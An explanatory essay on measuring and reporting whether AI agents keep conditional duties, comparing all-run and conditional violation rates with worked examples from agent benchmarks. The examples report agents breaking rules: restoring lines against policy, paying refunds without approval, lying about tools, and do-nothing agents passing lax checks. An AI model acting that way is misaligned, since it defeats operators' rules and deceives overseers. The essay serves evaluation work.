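# How to Report Whether AI Agents Keep Their Duties When the Duties Rarely Apply

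## Conditional duties and the numbers used to describe compliance

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as looking up an account, sending a message or paying out money. The organisations that deploy agents give them rules. A few of these rules always apply, but many are conditional, meaning they apply only when a certain situation comes up.

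To find out whether an agent keeps its rules, evaluators run it through a suite of test tasks and count violations. When a rule is conditional, they must also decide how to treat the runs in which its condition never arose. Those runs contain no violations because the agent had no opportunity to commit one. Evaluators who count them as successes can report very different figures from evaluators who exclude them, even if both use the same logs and calculate correctly.

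The gap is widest for rare situations. Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026), who present *SIT-Eval*, a method for testing conversational agents such as AI tutors, point out that natural dialogues contain few of these situations, but that an agent with millions of users will meet them thousands of times a day.

### Condition and required behaviour

Every conditional duty consists of a condition, which describes a situation, and a required behaviour, which describes what the agent must do or not do in that situation. Suppose an online shop gives its refund agent this duty: when a customer asks for a refund above $500, the agent shall not pay it without a human employee's approval. The condition is the request for more than $500, and the required behaviour is withholding the money until an employee approves. Real deployments have similar rules. BABL AI reports in *OpenAI Releases Practical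 Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* that OpenAI advises having agents pass high-risk decisions, including large refunds, to a human.

Researchers word these two-part duties in various ways. Mussabayev and colleagues use "if situation is P, follow rules Q", and Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, use a "when ..., the agent shall ..." template. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, defines an applicability condition and an obligation for each rule. Analysts in process mining, who check the event logs of businesses against rules, call the two parts an activation condition and a target condition (*Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery*, 2025).

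The wording of the condition decides which runs come under the duty. If the shop had written "when the agent pays a refund above $500", an agent that turned down every large request would never meet the condition. Under the wording above, the same agent meets the condition and keeps the duty each time. One of Huang's rules is a real example. It forbids a phone company's agent to restore a customer's line after the agent has seen a record that the contract ended. An agent that never opens the record never comes under the rule, even if the contract did end.

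Some evidence also suggests that evaluators judge compliance poorly when they assess a whole policy at once. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automated evaluators with human annotators on runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. On policy compliance, the evaluators' weighted agreement scores ranged from 0.595 to 0.672. A dummy evaluator that always answered "compliant" would have scored 0.688. The study proposes turning each clause of a policy into a test on individual events in the log, but leaves building and validating these tests as an open problem.

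### Four verdicts on a run

For one duty and one run, an evaluator can reach four verdicts. In the refund example they look like this:

- Not triggered: no customer asked for more than $500.
- Kept: a customer did ask, and the agent either obtained approval before paying or did not pay.
- Violated: the agent paid without approval.
- Undetermined: the agent paid, but the approval log is missing, so nobody can tell whether an employee agreed.

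Neither "not triggered" nor "undetermined" gives a clear yes or no, but the two should be kept separate because in an undetermined run the agent did face the duty and may have broken it. The standards body OASIS makes a similar distinction for access-control software, which grants or refuses requests to use a resource. It lists Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable as separate outcomes.

Schemes for testing AI systems differ in the labels they offer. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a suite that scores language models against a written policy, has a judge model choose between compliant, marginal, violation and not applicable. A marginal verdict means there was a lapse in the model's behaviour, and it counts as half a violation. This differs from an undetermined verdict, which means there was too little evidence to decide, and a scheme could have both.

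Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, a system for assessing agents that change records and accounts, gives an example of how undetermined verdicts arise and how much they can change a reported rate. In one group of eight tests, the agent's required output depended on a trusted reply to a clarifying question, and Gao withheld the reply. Six of the eight tests ran to completion, and five of those ended unresolved. Across all 30 completed tests in the study, the verdicts were 23 satisfied, 2 violated and 5 unresolved. The satisfaction rate is 92% if the unresolved tests are left out, 77% if they count as failures and 93% if they count as successes. Gao reports the last two figures as a range, and warns that it only shows the effect of counting the unresolved tests each way. It is not a confidence interval, and where the facts that would define the obligation are missing, there may be no right answer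 for the range to contain.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure for safety rules and rules about when to abstain. For quality rules, it excludes the verdict from the denominator and reports it separately. This seems a reasonable default, since losing a log should not improve an agent's safety record.

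### Runs, duty-run pairs and occasions

Several duties can apply in one run, and the same duty can apply more than once. An evaluator therefore has to choose whether to count whole runs, duty-run pairs (one duty judged on one run), or each occasion in a run when a duty's condition holds.

Huang's data show how much the reported violation rate depends on what is counted. Huang checked 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer-service agent, built on a February 2025 version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against twenty rules. The agent broke one of them, a formatting rule, in 452 runs. Excluding that rule, the checker found at least one violation in 338 runs, or 74%. Pairing each of the other nineteen rules with each run gives 8,664 pairs, and the checker found violations in 540 of them, or 6%. The rule's condition arose in only 3,467 of the pairs, and the violation rate among those was 16%. The percentage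 of runs with a violation also depends on how many rules the evaluator wrote down, because each extra rule gives a run another way to fail.

When a duty can recur within a run, the number of occasions can differ from the number of runs. In a separate check, Huang asked whether the agent's closing claims to have fixed a fault were supported by its own latest diagnostic. Of 181 claims, 123 were unsupported, and these occurred in 112 runs. Process mining has a strict convention for moving from occasions to runs. *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021) illustrates it with the rule "if *a* occurs, *b* must eventually follow". In one example log, *a* occurs twice and *b* follows only the first time, so the whole log counts as a violation even though the process met the rule on one of two occasions. Mussabayev and colleagues instead judge each of the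 agent's replies separately, reasoning that a verdict on a whole dialogue can mask errors in single turns.

### Three rates and the identity that links them

For a single duty, let *N* be the number of runs, *n* the number in which the duty's condition arose (the triggering cases), and *k* the number in which the agent violated the duty.

- The trigger rate is *q* = *n*/*N*.
- The conditional violation rate is *v* = *k*/*n*.
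- The all-run violation rate is *k*/*N*.

An agent cannot violate a duty in a run where the condition never arose, so all *k* violations lie among the *n* triggering cases. Multiplying the first two rates cancels *n*:

*q* × *v* = (*n*/*N*) × (*k*/*n*) = *k*/*N*

The all-run violation rate equals how often the duty applies multiplied by how often the agent breaks it when it applies.

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent in 1,000 runs and keeps complete logs. In 12 of those runs, a customer makes one request for a refund of more than $500. In 3 of those 12, the agent pays without approval.

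| Verdict | Runs |
|---|---|
| Not triggered | 988 |
| Kept | 9 |
| Violated | 3 |
| Undetermined | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The trigger rate is 1.2%, the conditional violation rate is 25%, and the all-run violation rate is 0.3% (1.2% of 25%). The shop can truthfully report either that its agent complied in 99.7% of all runs or that it violated the duty in 25% of the cases where the duty applied, leaving aside for now how precisely 12 cases can estimate that percentage. If the trigger rate and the conditional violation rate held over a million runs in real use, customers would make 12,000 large requests and the agent would pay 3,000 of them without approval.

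Nobody can recover the conditional rate from the all-run rate alone. An agent that received 300 large requests in 1,000 runs and mishandled 3 would also have an all-run violation rate of 0.3%, with a conditional rate of 1% instead of 25%. Three of Huang's telecom rules show the same thing in recorded runs:

| Rule | Triggering runs (of 456) | Violating runs | *q* | *v* | *q* × *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
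| Check the network before working on the SIM card | 47 | 18 | 10.3% | 38.3% | 3.9% |
| Run a diagnostic after a device fix | 435 | 23 | 95.4% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Do not restore a line after a record shows an ended contract | 32 | 30 | 7.0% | 93.8% | 6.6% |

The all-run rates are within three percentage points of each other, but the conditional rates range from 5% to 94% and reverse the order of the SIM-card rule and the diagnostic rule.

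The identity requires every rate to use the same unit. Suppose the shop's 12 large requests had come in only 10 runs, with two of the three unapproved payments in the same run. The conditional rate per occasion would still be 25%, but the trigger rate would be 1.0% of runs, and the all-run violation rate would be 0.2%, since only two runs would contain a violation. Multiplying 1.0% by 25% gives 0.25%, which is not a meaningful share. If runs are the unit throughout, 2 of the 10 triggering runs contain a violation, and 1.0% times 20% gives the correct 0.2%.

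If the condition never arises, *n* is zero and *v* is undefined. Some older metrics are still assigned a value in this case. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes a violation ratio, the share of activations that end in violation, which is 0 when a log contains no activations. The ratio is also 0 when every activation is fulfilled, so a reader needs the companion fulfilment ratio, which is 0 only in the first case, to tell the two apart.

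### Vacuous compliance

Of the refund agent's 997 runs without a violation, 988 contained no large request. These are cases of vacuous compliance, in which a duty counts as kept because its condition never arose. Because of these runs, the agent would have been 98.8% compliant over all runs even if it had paid out all 12 large refunds without asking anyone.

The count is logically correct, because a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. It becomes misleading when someone treats that truth as evidence about B. Computer scientists met this problem, which they call vacuity, in model checking, the automatic proof that a system design has a stated property. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) uses a standard example, the property "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never produces a request has this property even if its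 acknowledgment mechanism is broken or absent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with identifying the problem in 2001, along with an efficient way to detect it, and notes that commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity after a proof succeeds.

Tests can also be satisfied vacuously. A model checker checks whether the condition can arise anywhere in the system's possible behaviour, while a test suite covers only the runs that someone carried out. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a requirement that takes effect only if a speed signal exceeds 100 within a set period. Any recorded signal that stays at or below 100 for that period satisfies the requirement vacuously. Similarly, a suite of 1,000 small refunds would produce a perfect score on the refund duty, even though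 large requests can occur. *Bounded Loops* observes that the hand-written checks and test suites developers put around AI agents have no automatic vacuity detection comparable to that of model checkers, so whoever reports the results has to deal with the untriggered runs.

Evaluators can report compliance with conditional duties in four main ways. They can divide violations by all runs, whether or not the duty applied, or by only the cases that triggered the duty. Some evaluators report duty coverage, the share of stated duties that the test suite triggered at least a set number of times, alongside the rate, or withhold the rate when a duty had too few cases. Others combine the results for many duties into a single score.

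## Reporting violations over all runs

The shop's finance director may only want to know how many unapproved payments to expect, not how the agent behaves once a customer asks for a large refund. The all-run violation rate gives that number directly. At 0.3%, the shop should expect about three unapproved payments in the next thousand conversations, provided those conversations resemble the tested ones.

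Dividing by all runs is also a standard way to define a violation rate. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of how researchers build and evaluate agents, writes it as the mean of a flag over all *N* tasks:

ViolationRate = (1/*N*) Σ *z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if the agent violated a policy in task *i* and 0 if it did not, so the formula equals *k*/*N*. Xu's recovery rate, by contrast, is the share of tasks with a tool failure that the agent still completes. The violation rate is not restricted to tasks in which a policy applied, so vacuous compliance lowers it.

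### Why evaluators divide by everything

The evaluator knows *N* before the test starts, and it is the same for every model and every duty. Nobody can reduce it afterwards by arguing that the duty did not apply in an inconvenient run. *N* is never zero, so the rate is always defined.

The all-run rate also requires less judgement. An evaluator can count the shop's violations by searching the logs for payments above $500 that have no approval. For the conditional rate, the evaluator must also find every large request that the agent handled properly, including those it turned down. Customers do not always name an amount, so the evaluator must sometimes judge whether a request was large.

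Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the less demanding method. They tested 15 models on customer-service tasks and general research questions, and had a language model check the record of each run against a list of constraints, such as verifying the customer's identity and charging the correct amount. For each constraint, the judge model answers yes or no to whether the agent violated it. The instructions include no separate answer for a constraint that never came up, so it is recorded as not violated. The compliance score is the share of tasks without any violation. The judge still has to consider some context, because under the instructions, showing users data they asked for is not a privacy violation.

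The best argument for the all-run rate is that it is the right rate for calculating expected harm. Rabanser and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the expected severity of a violation, and they take that probability over all tasks. If an unapproved refund costs the shop $200 on average, an all-run rate of 0.3% means an expected loss of $0.60 per conversation, or $600,000 over a million conversations. At that rate, the loss is the same whether large requests are rare and the agent often mishandles them or they are common and it rarely does, so a shop deciding how much money to set aside doesn't need to know which is true.

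Expected harm can still be a poor summary when a few violations are catastrophic. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### A benchmark in which the duty always applies

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) uses the all-run formula to measure whether agents respect United States copyright law. The agent chooses pictures for a website, for merchandise such as T-shirts, or for an investor presentation. It can choose from 100 photographs in the public domain and 100 from a commercial picture library. Hui and colleagues matched the two groups for subject and quality, so the agent has to read the copyright notice in a picture's file data to tell them apart. The violation rate is the share of tasks in which the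 agent selects at least one picture from the commercial library.

They tested 11 models available in December 2025, with 240 runs for each combination of task, prompt and environment. In the standard environment, Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest average violation rate, at 27.6%, and Llama-4-Scout had the highest, at 48.6%. Human participants averaged 30.5%.

Every task in *Copyright-Bench* requires a choice from a pool that contains restricted pictures, so the duty not to choose one applies in every run. The trigger rate is 100%, and the all-run and conditional rates are equal. The formula therefore suits this benchmark, but this doesn't show that it suits duties that rarely apply. The result also doesn't predict how often a company's agent will infringe copyright in ordinary work, because most office tasks don't involve choosing a photograph.

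A narrower wording would change this, as it would for Huang's rule about ended contracts. If the duty applied only after the agent had read a copyright notice, it would not cover agents that never opened the file data. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violating runs and attributed about 45% of the violations to such agents.

### Adding irrelevant runs

The all-run rate becomes hard to interpret when most runs in a suite don't involve the duty. Suppose the shop adds 1,000 runs in which customers ask about opening hours. None involves a refund, so the agent commits no further violations of the refund duty. The suite now has 3 violations in 2,000 runs, and the rate has fallen from 0.3% to 0.15% even though the agent hasn't changed.

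| Test suite | Runs | Large requests | Violations | All-run rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large requests only | 12 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| Original suite | 1,000 | 12 | 3 | 0.3% | 25% |
| With 1,000 irrelevant runs added | 2,000 | 12 | 3 | 0.15% | 25% |
| With 9,000 irrelevant runs added | 10,000 | 12 | 3 | 0.03% | 25% |

If the shop released only agents with a rate below 0.2%, this one would fail on the original suite and pass on the one with 2,000 runs. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the all-run rate for older duties falls when a team writes new tests each time its agent gains a feature. Fixing the denominator in advance doesn't help, because somebody still has to decide how many irrelevant runs to include.

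The rate therefore describes deployment only if large requests are about as common in the suite as they are among real customers, and if they resemble real ones. The rate would still be misleading with the right proportion of large refunds if every test customer were polite and every real one tried to talk the agent out of asking for approval.

Dilution distorts release thresholds and comparisons between suites, but comparisons between models on a single suite are safer. If customers alone determine when the duty applies, irrelevant runs lower every model's rate by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A second agent that mishandled one of the 12 large requests would have a third of the first agent's violation rate in every row of the table.

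The ranking is less informative when the agent's own actions determine whether a duty applies. Suppose the shop has another rule: when the agent opens a customer's stored card details, it shall hide the card number in its reply. Two agents each go through the same 1,000 tasks:

| | Runs in which the agent opens card details | Runs in which it shows the number | All-run rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
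| Agent A | 400 | 8 | 0.8% | 2% |
| Agent B | 10 | 8 | 0.8% | 80% |

Customers are equally exposed to both agents. In terms of present harm, I think Agent B also deserves some credit for leaving card details alone when it does not need them, which the all-run rate reflects and the conditional rate does not. But when Agent B does open card details, it almost never follows the rule about hiding the number. If the shop added a service that made Agent B open them as often as Agent A does, and its conditional rate stayed the same, it would show the number in about 320 of every 1,000 runs.

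### Violation rates in real traffic

Much of the dilution problem disappears if evaluators sample real use instead of writing a test suite. Conversations about opening hours then belong in the denominator because they are part of what the agent does.

OpenAI published rates of this kind in June 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. After the newer model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on its real replies. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four deployments.

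Their denominator is every sampled reply, whether or not the conversation came anywhere near the kind of misbehaviour in question. They report incidents per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply. For GPT-5.4 in real use, some of the rates were:

| Misbehaviour | Incidents per 100,000 replies | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 0.32% |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 0.21% |
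| Sexual content | 110.2 | 0.11% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 0.016% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 0.004% |

One sample of replies serves all 20 categories, whereas conditional rates would need a separate count of triggering cases for each category.

Williams and colleagues also compared these rates with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use prompts from real conversations that had led a model to misbehave. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing on those prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. In 13 comparisons where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. OpenAI chose the challenging prompts because they had caused failures, rather than sampling from all cases where the rule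 applied, so their failure rate is not a true conditional rate. Still, the comparison supports the defenders' view that estimates of how often users will meet a violation should start from ordinary traffic.

OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the forecasts had a median error of 1.5 times in either direction. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did at least as well as the forecasts on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had performed a search. The forecast was 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software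 and the live product, and less to changes in what users asked.

The mix of conversations also mattered. Replaying WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. For the median category, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during this time, so users may not account for all of the variation.

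Even a traffic sample leaves some traffic out. The ChatGPT figures cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they exclude business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. Much of the work that companies give to agents falls into these groups. The researchers ran a separate trial on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own employees. In that trial, another language model imitated the responses of the agent's tools, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could have caused the harms they were trying to forecast.

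### Publishing the two components

A traffic sample solves the problem of irrelevant runs, but the all-run rate still combines how often a duty applies with how often the model breaks it. For example, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4. The forecast for GPT-5.4, which used conversations from GPT-5.2's users, was 198.2, so a change in what users asked for probably explains little of the rise. But how often tools are used or mentioned also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 may have made claims about its tools in more of its replies, or a larger share of its claims may have been false, and the all-run rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

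Defenders of the all-run rate can argue that an evaluator could publish the trigger rate and the conditional rate alongside it. I think they are right, but doing so gives up a practical advantage of the method, which is that nobody has to judge when the duty applied. Someone would have to identify every reply in which the model made a claim about its tools, including the true claims.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that there is no fixed distribution of demands over which to average an agent's failure rate, because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it, and its software and users keep changing. This is a strong objection to treating an all-run rate as a lasting property of an agent, but a much weaker one to counting what happened in a stated period of use. Williams and colleagues accordingly describe their forecasts as conditional on the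 traffic they sampled. An all-run rate should come with the source of the runs, the dates and any exclusions.

Violations of rare duties are hard to measure even with this much data. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it keeps targeted tests for rarer failures. If a duty applies once in 100,000 messages and the model breaks it half the time, violations occur once in 200,000 messages, which is exactly at that limit.

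## Reporting a rate over triggering cases only

Evaluators can instead divide violations by the triggering cases alone, so that irrelevant runs cannot dilute the rate.

Evaluators who favour this denominator argue that a run is evidence about a duty only if the agent had a chance to break it. A customer who asks about opening hours doesn't test how the shop's agent handles large refunds, so that conversation should count as neither a pass nor a fail on the refund duty. Tan and colleagues write that "an uncovered constraint is not a violation", and they don't score it as a pass either. For the refund agent, this denominator excludes 988 runs and leaves 12, of which the agent kept the duty in 9 and violated it in 3.

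The conditional rate is also more useful when the trigger rate is about to change, as with the agent that might soon open card details more often. Using it to forecast assumes that the agent will treat the new cases as it treated the old ones, which the shop would still have to check.

### From instructions to verdicts

Tan and colleagues apply this principle to skills, which are documents of reusable instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of work, such as editing spreadsheets or reading PDF files. They first turn each document into a list of constraints. They give a language model the document and some hand-worked examples, and it drafts constraints in the form "When (condition), the agent shall (behaviour)" and records the passage each one is based on. Human auditors then split drafts that contain two demands, merge duplicates and correct conditions. They discard anything that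 doesn't require observable behaviour, such as the author's name or an explanation of why the skill exists. The 202 skills in the study yielded 4,283 constraints.

Many of the original instructions have no explicit condition, but the finished constraints add one, even to instructions that say "always" or "never". One instruction tells agents always to use Excel formulas instead of calculating values in Python and typing in the results. The finished constraint applies when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, and requires it to use formulas for them. Similarly, an instruction never to impose standard formatting on files with an established style becomes a constraint that applies when the agent modifies such a file.

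The next step is to judge each constraint against the observable record of a run, including the user's request, the agent's messages and tool calls, and any files it changed. The judge answers two questions in a fixed order:

1. Did the condition arise? If it didn't, the label is "not covered" and the judge stops there.
2. If it did, did the agent do what the constraint requires? The label is "Pass" if so, and "Fail" if the agent did something else or left the required step out.

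The instruction to use formulas is triggered only when an agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, not when it loads the spreadsheet skill or even discusses the instruction. The agent then passes if it writes formulas into the workbook and fails if it calculates the totals in Python and enters them as fixed numbers. Its claim in a closing message that it used formulas doesn't count as evidence.

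Asking first whether the duty applied separates an agent that wrote the formulas from one that never opened a spreadsheet. Both agents would get the same answer under the single yes-or-no question in Rabanser and colleagues' study.

None of the three labels covers an undetermined verdict, and Tan and colleagues are not quite consistent about missing evidence. In their introduction, a constraint counts as covered only if there is enough evidence to judge the agent's behaviour, so a run with a lost log would be excluded from the denominator. Their formal definition requires only that the condition arose, and they fail an agent whose record contains no action showing that it used formulas. An evaluator who adopts the scheme should choose between these readings before looking at the results.

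Tan and colleagues used the method on SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks with accompanying skills, to test five agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents passed 73.3% of the constraints that came up in runs that completed the task, and 69.5% in runs that failed it. The conditional violation rate was therefore 26.7% even when agents completed the task, and 30.5% when they failed.

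The same denominator works when a program does the judging. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) presents a method for generating business tasks together with the checks that score them. Rana and Ivanov used it to build 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used business software package. After each run, a program inspects the final records and returns PASS, FAIL or NA for each check. NA means the rule did not apply, as when an invoicing rule is checked on a task with no invoicing policy. The constraint score is 100 times the number of passes divided by the total number of passes and failures, so NA results don't count toward the numerator or the denominator.

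How much this matters depends on how many checks don't apply. Easy tasks in the set average about 56 scored checks, and hard ones average about 123. An agent that failed 4 of 56 checks would score 93. If the program also counted 67 checks irrelevant to the task as passes, the agent would score 97 for the same work.

### Activations in process mining

Researchers in process mining used this denominator long before anyone tested AI agents. Burattin, Maggi and colleagues (2012), in *Techniques for a Posteriori Analysis of Declarative Processes*, used the concept of an activation to measure the health of a business process. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* defines an activation as an event that, under a rule, imposes an obligation on other events in the same case. For example, if a discount must follow every payment by a gold client, only gold clients'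 payments activate the rule. Each activation ends in a fulfilment or a violation, and analysts divide the number of fulfilments or violations by the number of activations.

One of the case studies in *Conformance Checking* uses 46,616 cases from the service desk of Rabobank, a Dutch bank, where customers report computer problems. The analysts checked whether staff closed each call within 12 hours of opening it, first for all calls and then for two particular types. The last column below divides the violations by all 46,607 recorded openings:

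| Calls covered by the rule | Activations | Violations | Share of activations | Share of all openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 46,607 | 24,392 | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Type KM0000611 | 446 | 386 | 86.5% | 0.83% |
| Type KM0002043 | 773 | 48 | 6.2% | 0.10% |

The rates over activations show that the desk was late with most calls of the first rarer type and on time with nearly all of the second. When late closures are measured against all openings, they look like a minor problem for both types. *Conformance Checking* takes the difference between the types as a sign that the second is generally more urgent. A sensible service desk would deal with urgent calls first, so the difference doesn't prove that the staff neglected anyone.

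A conditional rate can be misleading if its condition is badly defined. In records from a Dutch hospital, analysts checked whether patients with a diagnosis that included ovarian cancer had a blood test for the tumour marker CA-125 in the 15 days before each follow-up visit. Of the 343 visits, 242 (71%) had no such test. But a patient may have several follow-ups, and some of these visits probably related to a different examination, such as an ultrasound scan, so the blood test may not have been due. The hospital's true failure rate could therefore be much lower than 71%.

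Some process-mining tools also lower a rule's score when it seldom applies. In *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (2019), support is the share of activations that end in fulfilment, and confidence is support multiplied by the share of cases in which the rule was activated at least once. In the paper's worked example, a log of seven cases contains ten activations, eight of them fulfilled, so support is 80%. Six of the seven cases contain an activation, so confidence is about 69%.

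Confidence is useful to an analyst searching a log for rules that describe most of a company's work, but it would be a poor measure of whether an agent keeps a rare duty. The refund agent's support is 75%, but its confidence is 0.9%, and would be only 1.2% if it had obtained approval for all 12 large refunds. The all-run compliance rate errs in the opposite direction, overstating how well the agent keeps the duty.

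### The ended-contract rule

Huang's telecom runs show how the choice of denominator changes an actual agent's violation rate. The agent attempted each of 114 tau2-bench tasks four times, for a total of 456 runs, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. Huang extracted the twenty rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide and linked each to its source passage. Two were repaired after a human audit. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model, so the results illustrate how to count violations but don't indicate how current agents behave.

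Huang writes the rule against restoring a line after an ended contract in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Slightly simplified, it is:

G ∀ℓ (*e*(ℓ) → G ¬*resume*(ℓ))

Here ℓ is a phone line, and *e*(ℓ) is true when a record has shown the agent that the line's contract has ended. G means "from this point on, always", and ¬ means "not". In words, once the agent has seen such a record for any line, it must not restore that line for the rest of the run.

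The formula is true of every run without such a record, so Huang's checker separately tests whether *e*(ℓ) became true for at least one line.

In one run, the agent looked up a suspended line whose record listed a contract end date of 31 January 2025. The customer paid an overdue bill, and the agent restored the line. It later transferred the customer to a human colleague. The benchmark gave this run full marks because its scoring for the task required only the transfer.

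The rule applied in 32 of the suite's 456 runs, and the agent broke it in 30 of those 32. That is 94% of the triggering cases but only 6.6% of all runs. The rate over all runs makes compliance look reasonable because the rule never applied in 424 of the 426 runs without a violation. The agent kept the rule in the other two.

The benchmark passed 22 of the 30 runs that included a forbidden restoration, about one in ten of its 225 passes. A developer who saw the task scores and an all-run violation rate of 6.6% could reasonably conclude that the agent breaks the rule only occasionally. The conditional rate shows that the agent almost never followed the rule when it applied, which is a different problem and suggests a stronger remedy. Huang replayed the recorded restoration calls through an automatic check that refuses to restore a line after such a record, and the check rejected all 30. The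 replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Small and unequal denominators

The main drawback of leaving out the untriggered runs is that few cases may remain. One more violation among the refund agent's 12 large requests would raise its conditional rate from 25% to 33%. In the telecom data, changing one verdict moves the rate for the ended-contract rule by about 3 percentage points. It moves the rate for a rule that allows at most one tool call per message by only 0.2 points, because that rule applied in all 456 runs. The 32 ended-contract runs may also contain less information than 32 independent runs would, because with four attempts at each task, they could come from as few as eight tasks.

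A table of percentages hides these differences, so every conditional rate should come with its counts, such as "30 of 32" or "0 of 456".

Unequal denominators also make it harder to decide which problem to fix first. Two more of Huang's rules concern steps in repairing a customer's phone:

| Rule | Triggering runs | Violating runs | Conditional rate | All-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the status bar before a device fix when there is no service | 113 | 92 | 81% | 20% |
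| Confirm that the SIM card works after reseating it | 218 | 118 | 54% | 26% |

The agent is worse at following the status-bar rule, but it breaks the SIM-card rule in more conversations. The conditional rate identifies the instruction that the agent handles worst. To reduce the number of faulty conversations, the developer might do better to start with the SIM-card rule, assuming that both faults are equally serious and easy to fix.

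Rates are harder to compare when the agent's behaviour affects which duties apply. In Tan and colleagues' study, runs that completed the task triggered more of the constraints. The pass rates of 73.3% and 69.5% therefore cover different sets of instructions, which may partly explain the gap between them.

A similar problem affects their attempt to repair the skills. They put more emphasis on the instructions that agents had broken in failed tasks, reran those tasks, and judged the same constraints again. Each agent now passed between 44% and 66% of the constraints that came up again. If the stronger wording led an agent to avoid a situation, the corresponding constraint would drop out of the denominator, and the pass rate would not show whether avoiding the situation was an improvement or a way of skipping necessary work.

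An agent can take this to an extreme by doing nothing. Rana and Ivanov note that do-nothing agents pass 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, because its checker accepts empty responses. In their own tasks, whether a rule applies can depend on the final records, which the agent's actions can change. So when a task requires the agent to screen orders or repair a broken supply plan, they set its whole score to zero if it leaves the relevant records untouched or the broken plan in place. They also ran a do-nothing agent on all 300 tasks, and it scored zero on every one. Evaluators who use conditional rates need to check separately whether the agent did its job.

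### Duties that never came up

A conditional rate gives no information about a duty that the suite never triggered. Suppose the shop also requires its agent to pass every report of a stolen card to the fraud team, but no customer in the 1,000 runs reports one. With zero violations in zero cases, the rate is undefined. Reporting it as undefined is more honest than reporting 100% compliance. But if the shop publishes only the duties that have a rate, the report will omit the fraud duty, and readers won't know whether the shop failed to test it or never imposed it.

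Huang's suite triggered each of the twenty telecom rules at least 32 times, but the SkillsBench runs triggered, on average, fewer than half of the constraints that Tan and colleagues had extracted. The pass rates from those runs don't measure how the agents would have handled the rest.

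## Reporting coverage beside the rate, or withholding the rate

The refund agent's 25% violation rate was based on 12 large requests, and its record on stolen cards was based on no cases. Some evaluators argue that a compliance rate should always appear with the amount of testing behind it, because readers otherwise can't tell a well-tested duty from one that hardly came up. A stricter version is to set a minimum number of triggering cases and report "not enough cases" instead of a percentage for any duty that falls short.

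### Three figures called coverage

People use the word "coverage" for at least three different quantities:

- The share of duties that the tests triggered. If the shop gives its agent ten duties and the tests trigger eight, this is 80%.
- The number of triggering cases for each duty, such as 12 for the refund duty.
- The share of the known kinds of triggering situation that the tests sampled. A customer might simply ask for a large refund, threaten a bad review, or claim that a manager has already approved the payment. If all 12 customers simply asked, the tests sampled one kind out of three.

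A suite can do well on one of these and badly on the others. If the shop ran its 12 large requests a hundred times each, it would have 1,200 cases for the refund duty, but none would involve a stolen card or a customer who lies about a manager.

The share of duties covered also depends on how many cases a duty needs to count as covered. The telecom runs that Huang analysed triggered all twenty rules at least once, eighteen in at least 50 runs, and thirteen in at least 100. Duty coverage is therefore 100% if the minimum is one run, 90% if it is 50, and 65% if it is 100.

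### How much of a rulebook the tests reach

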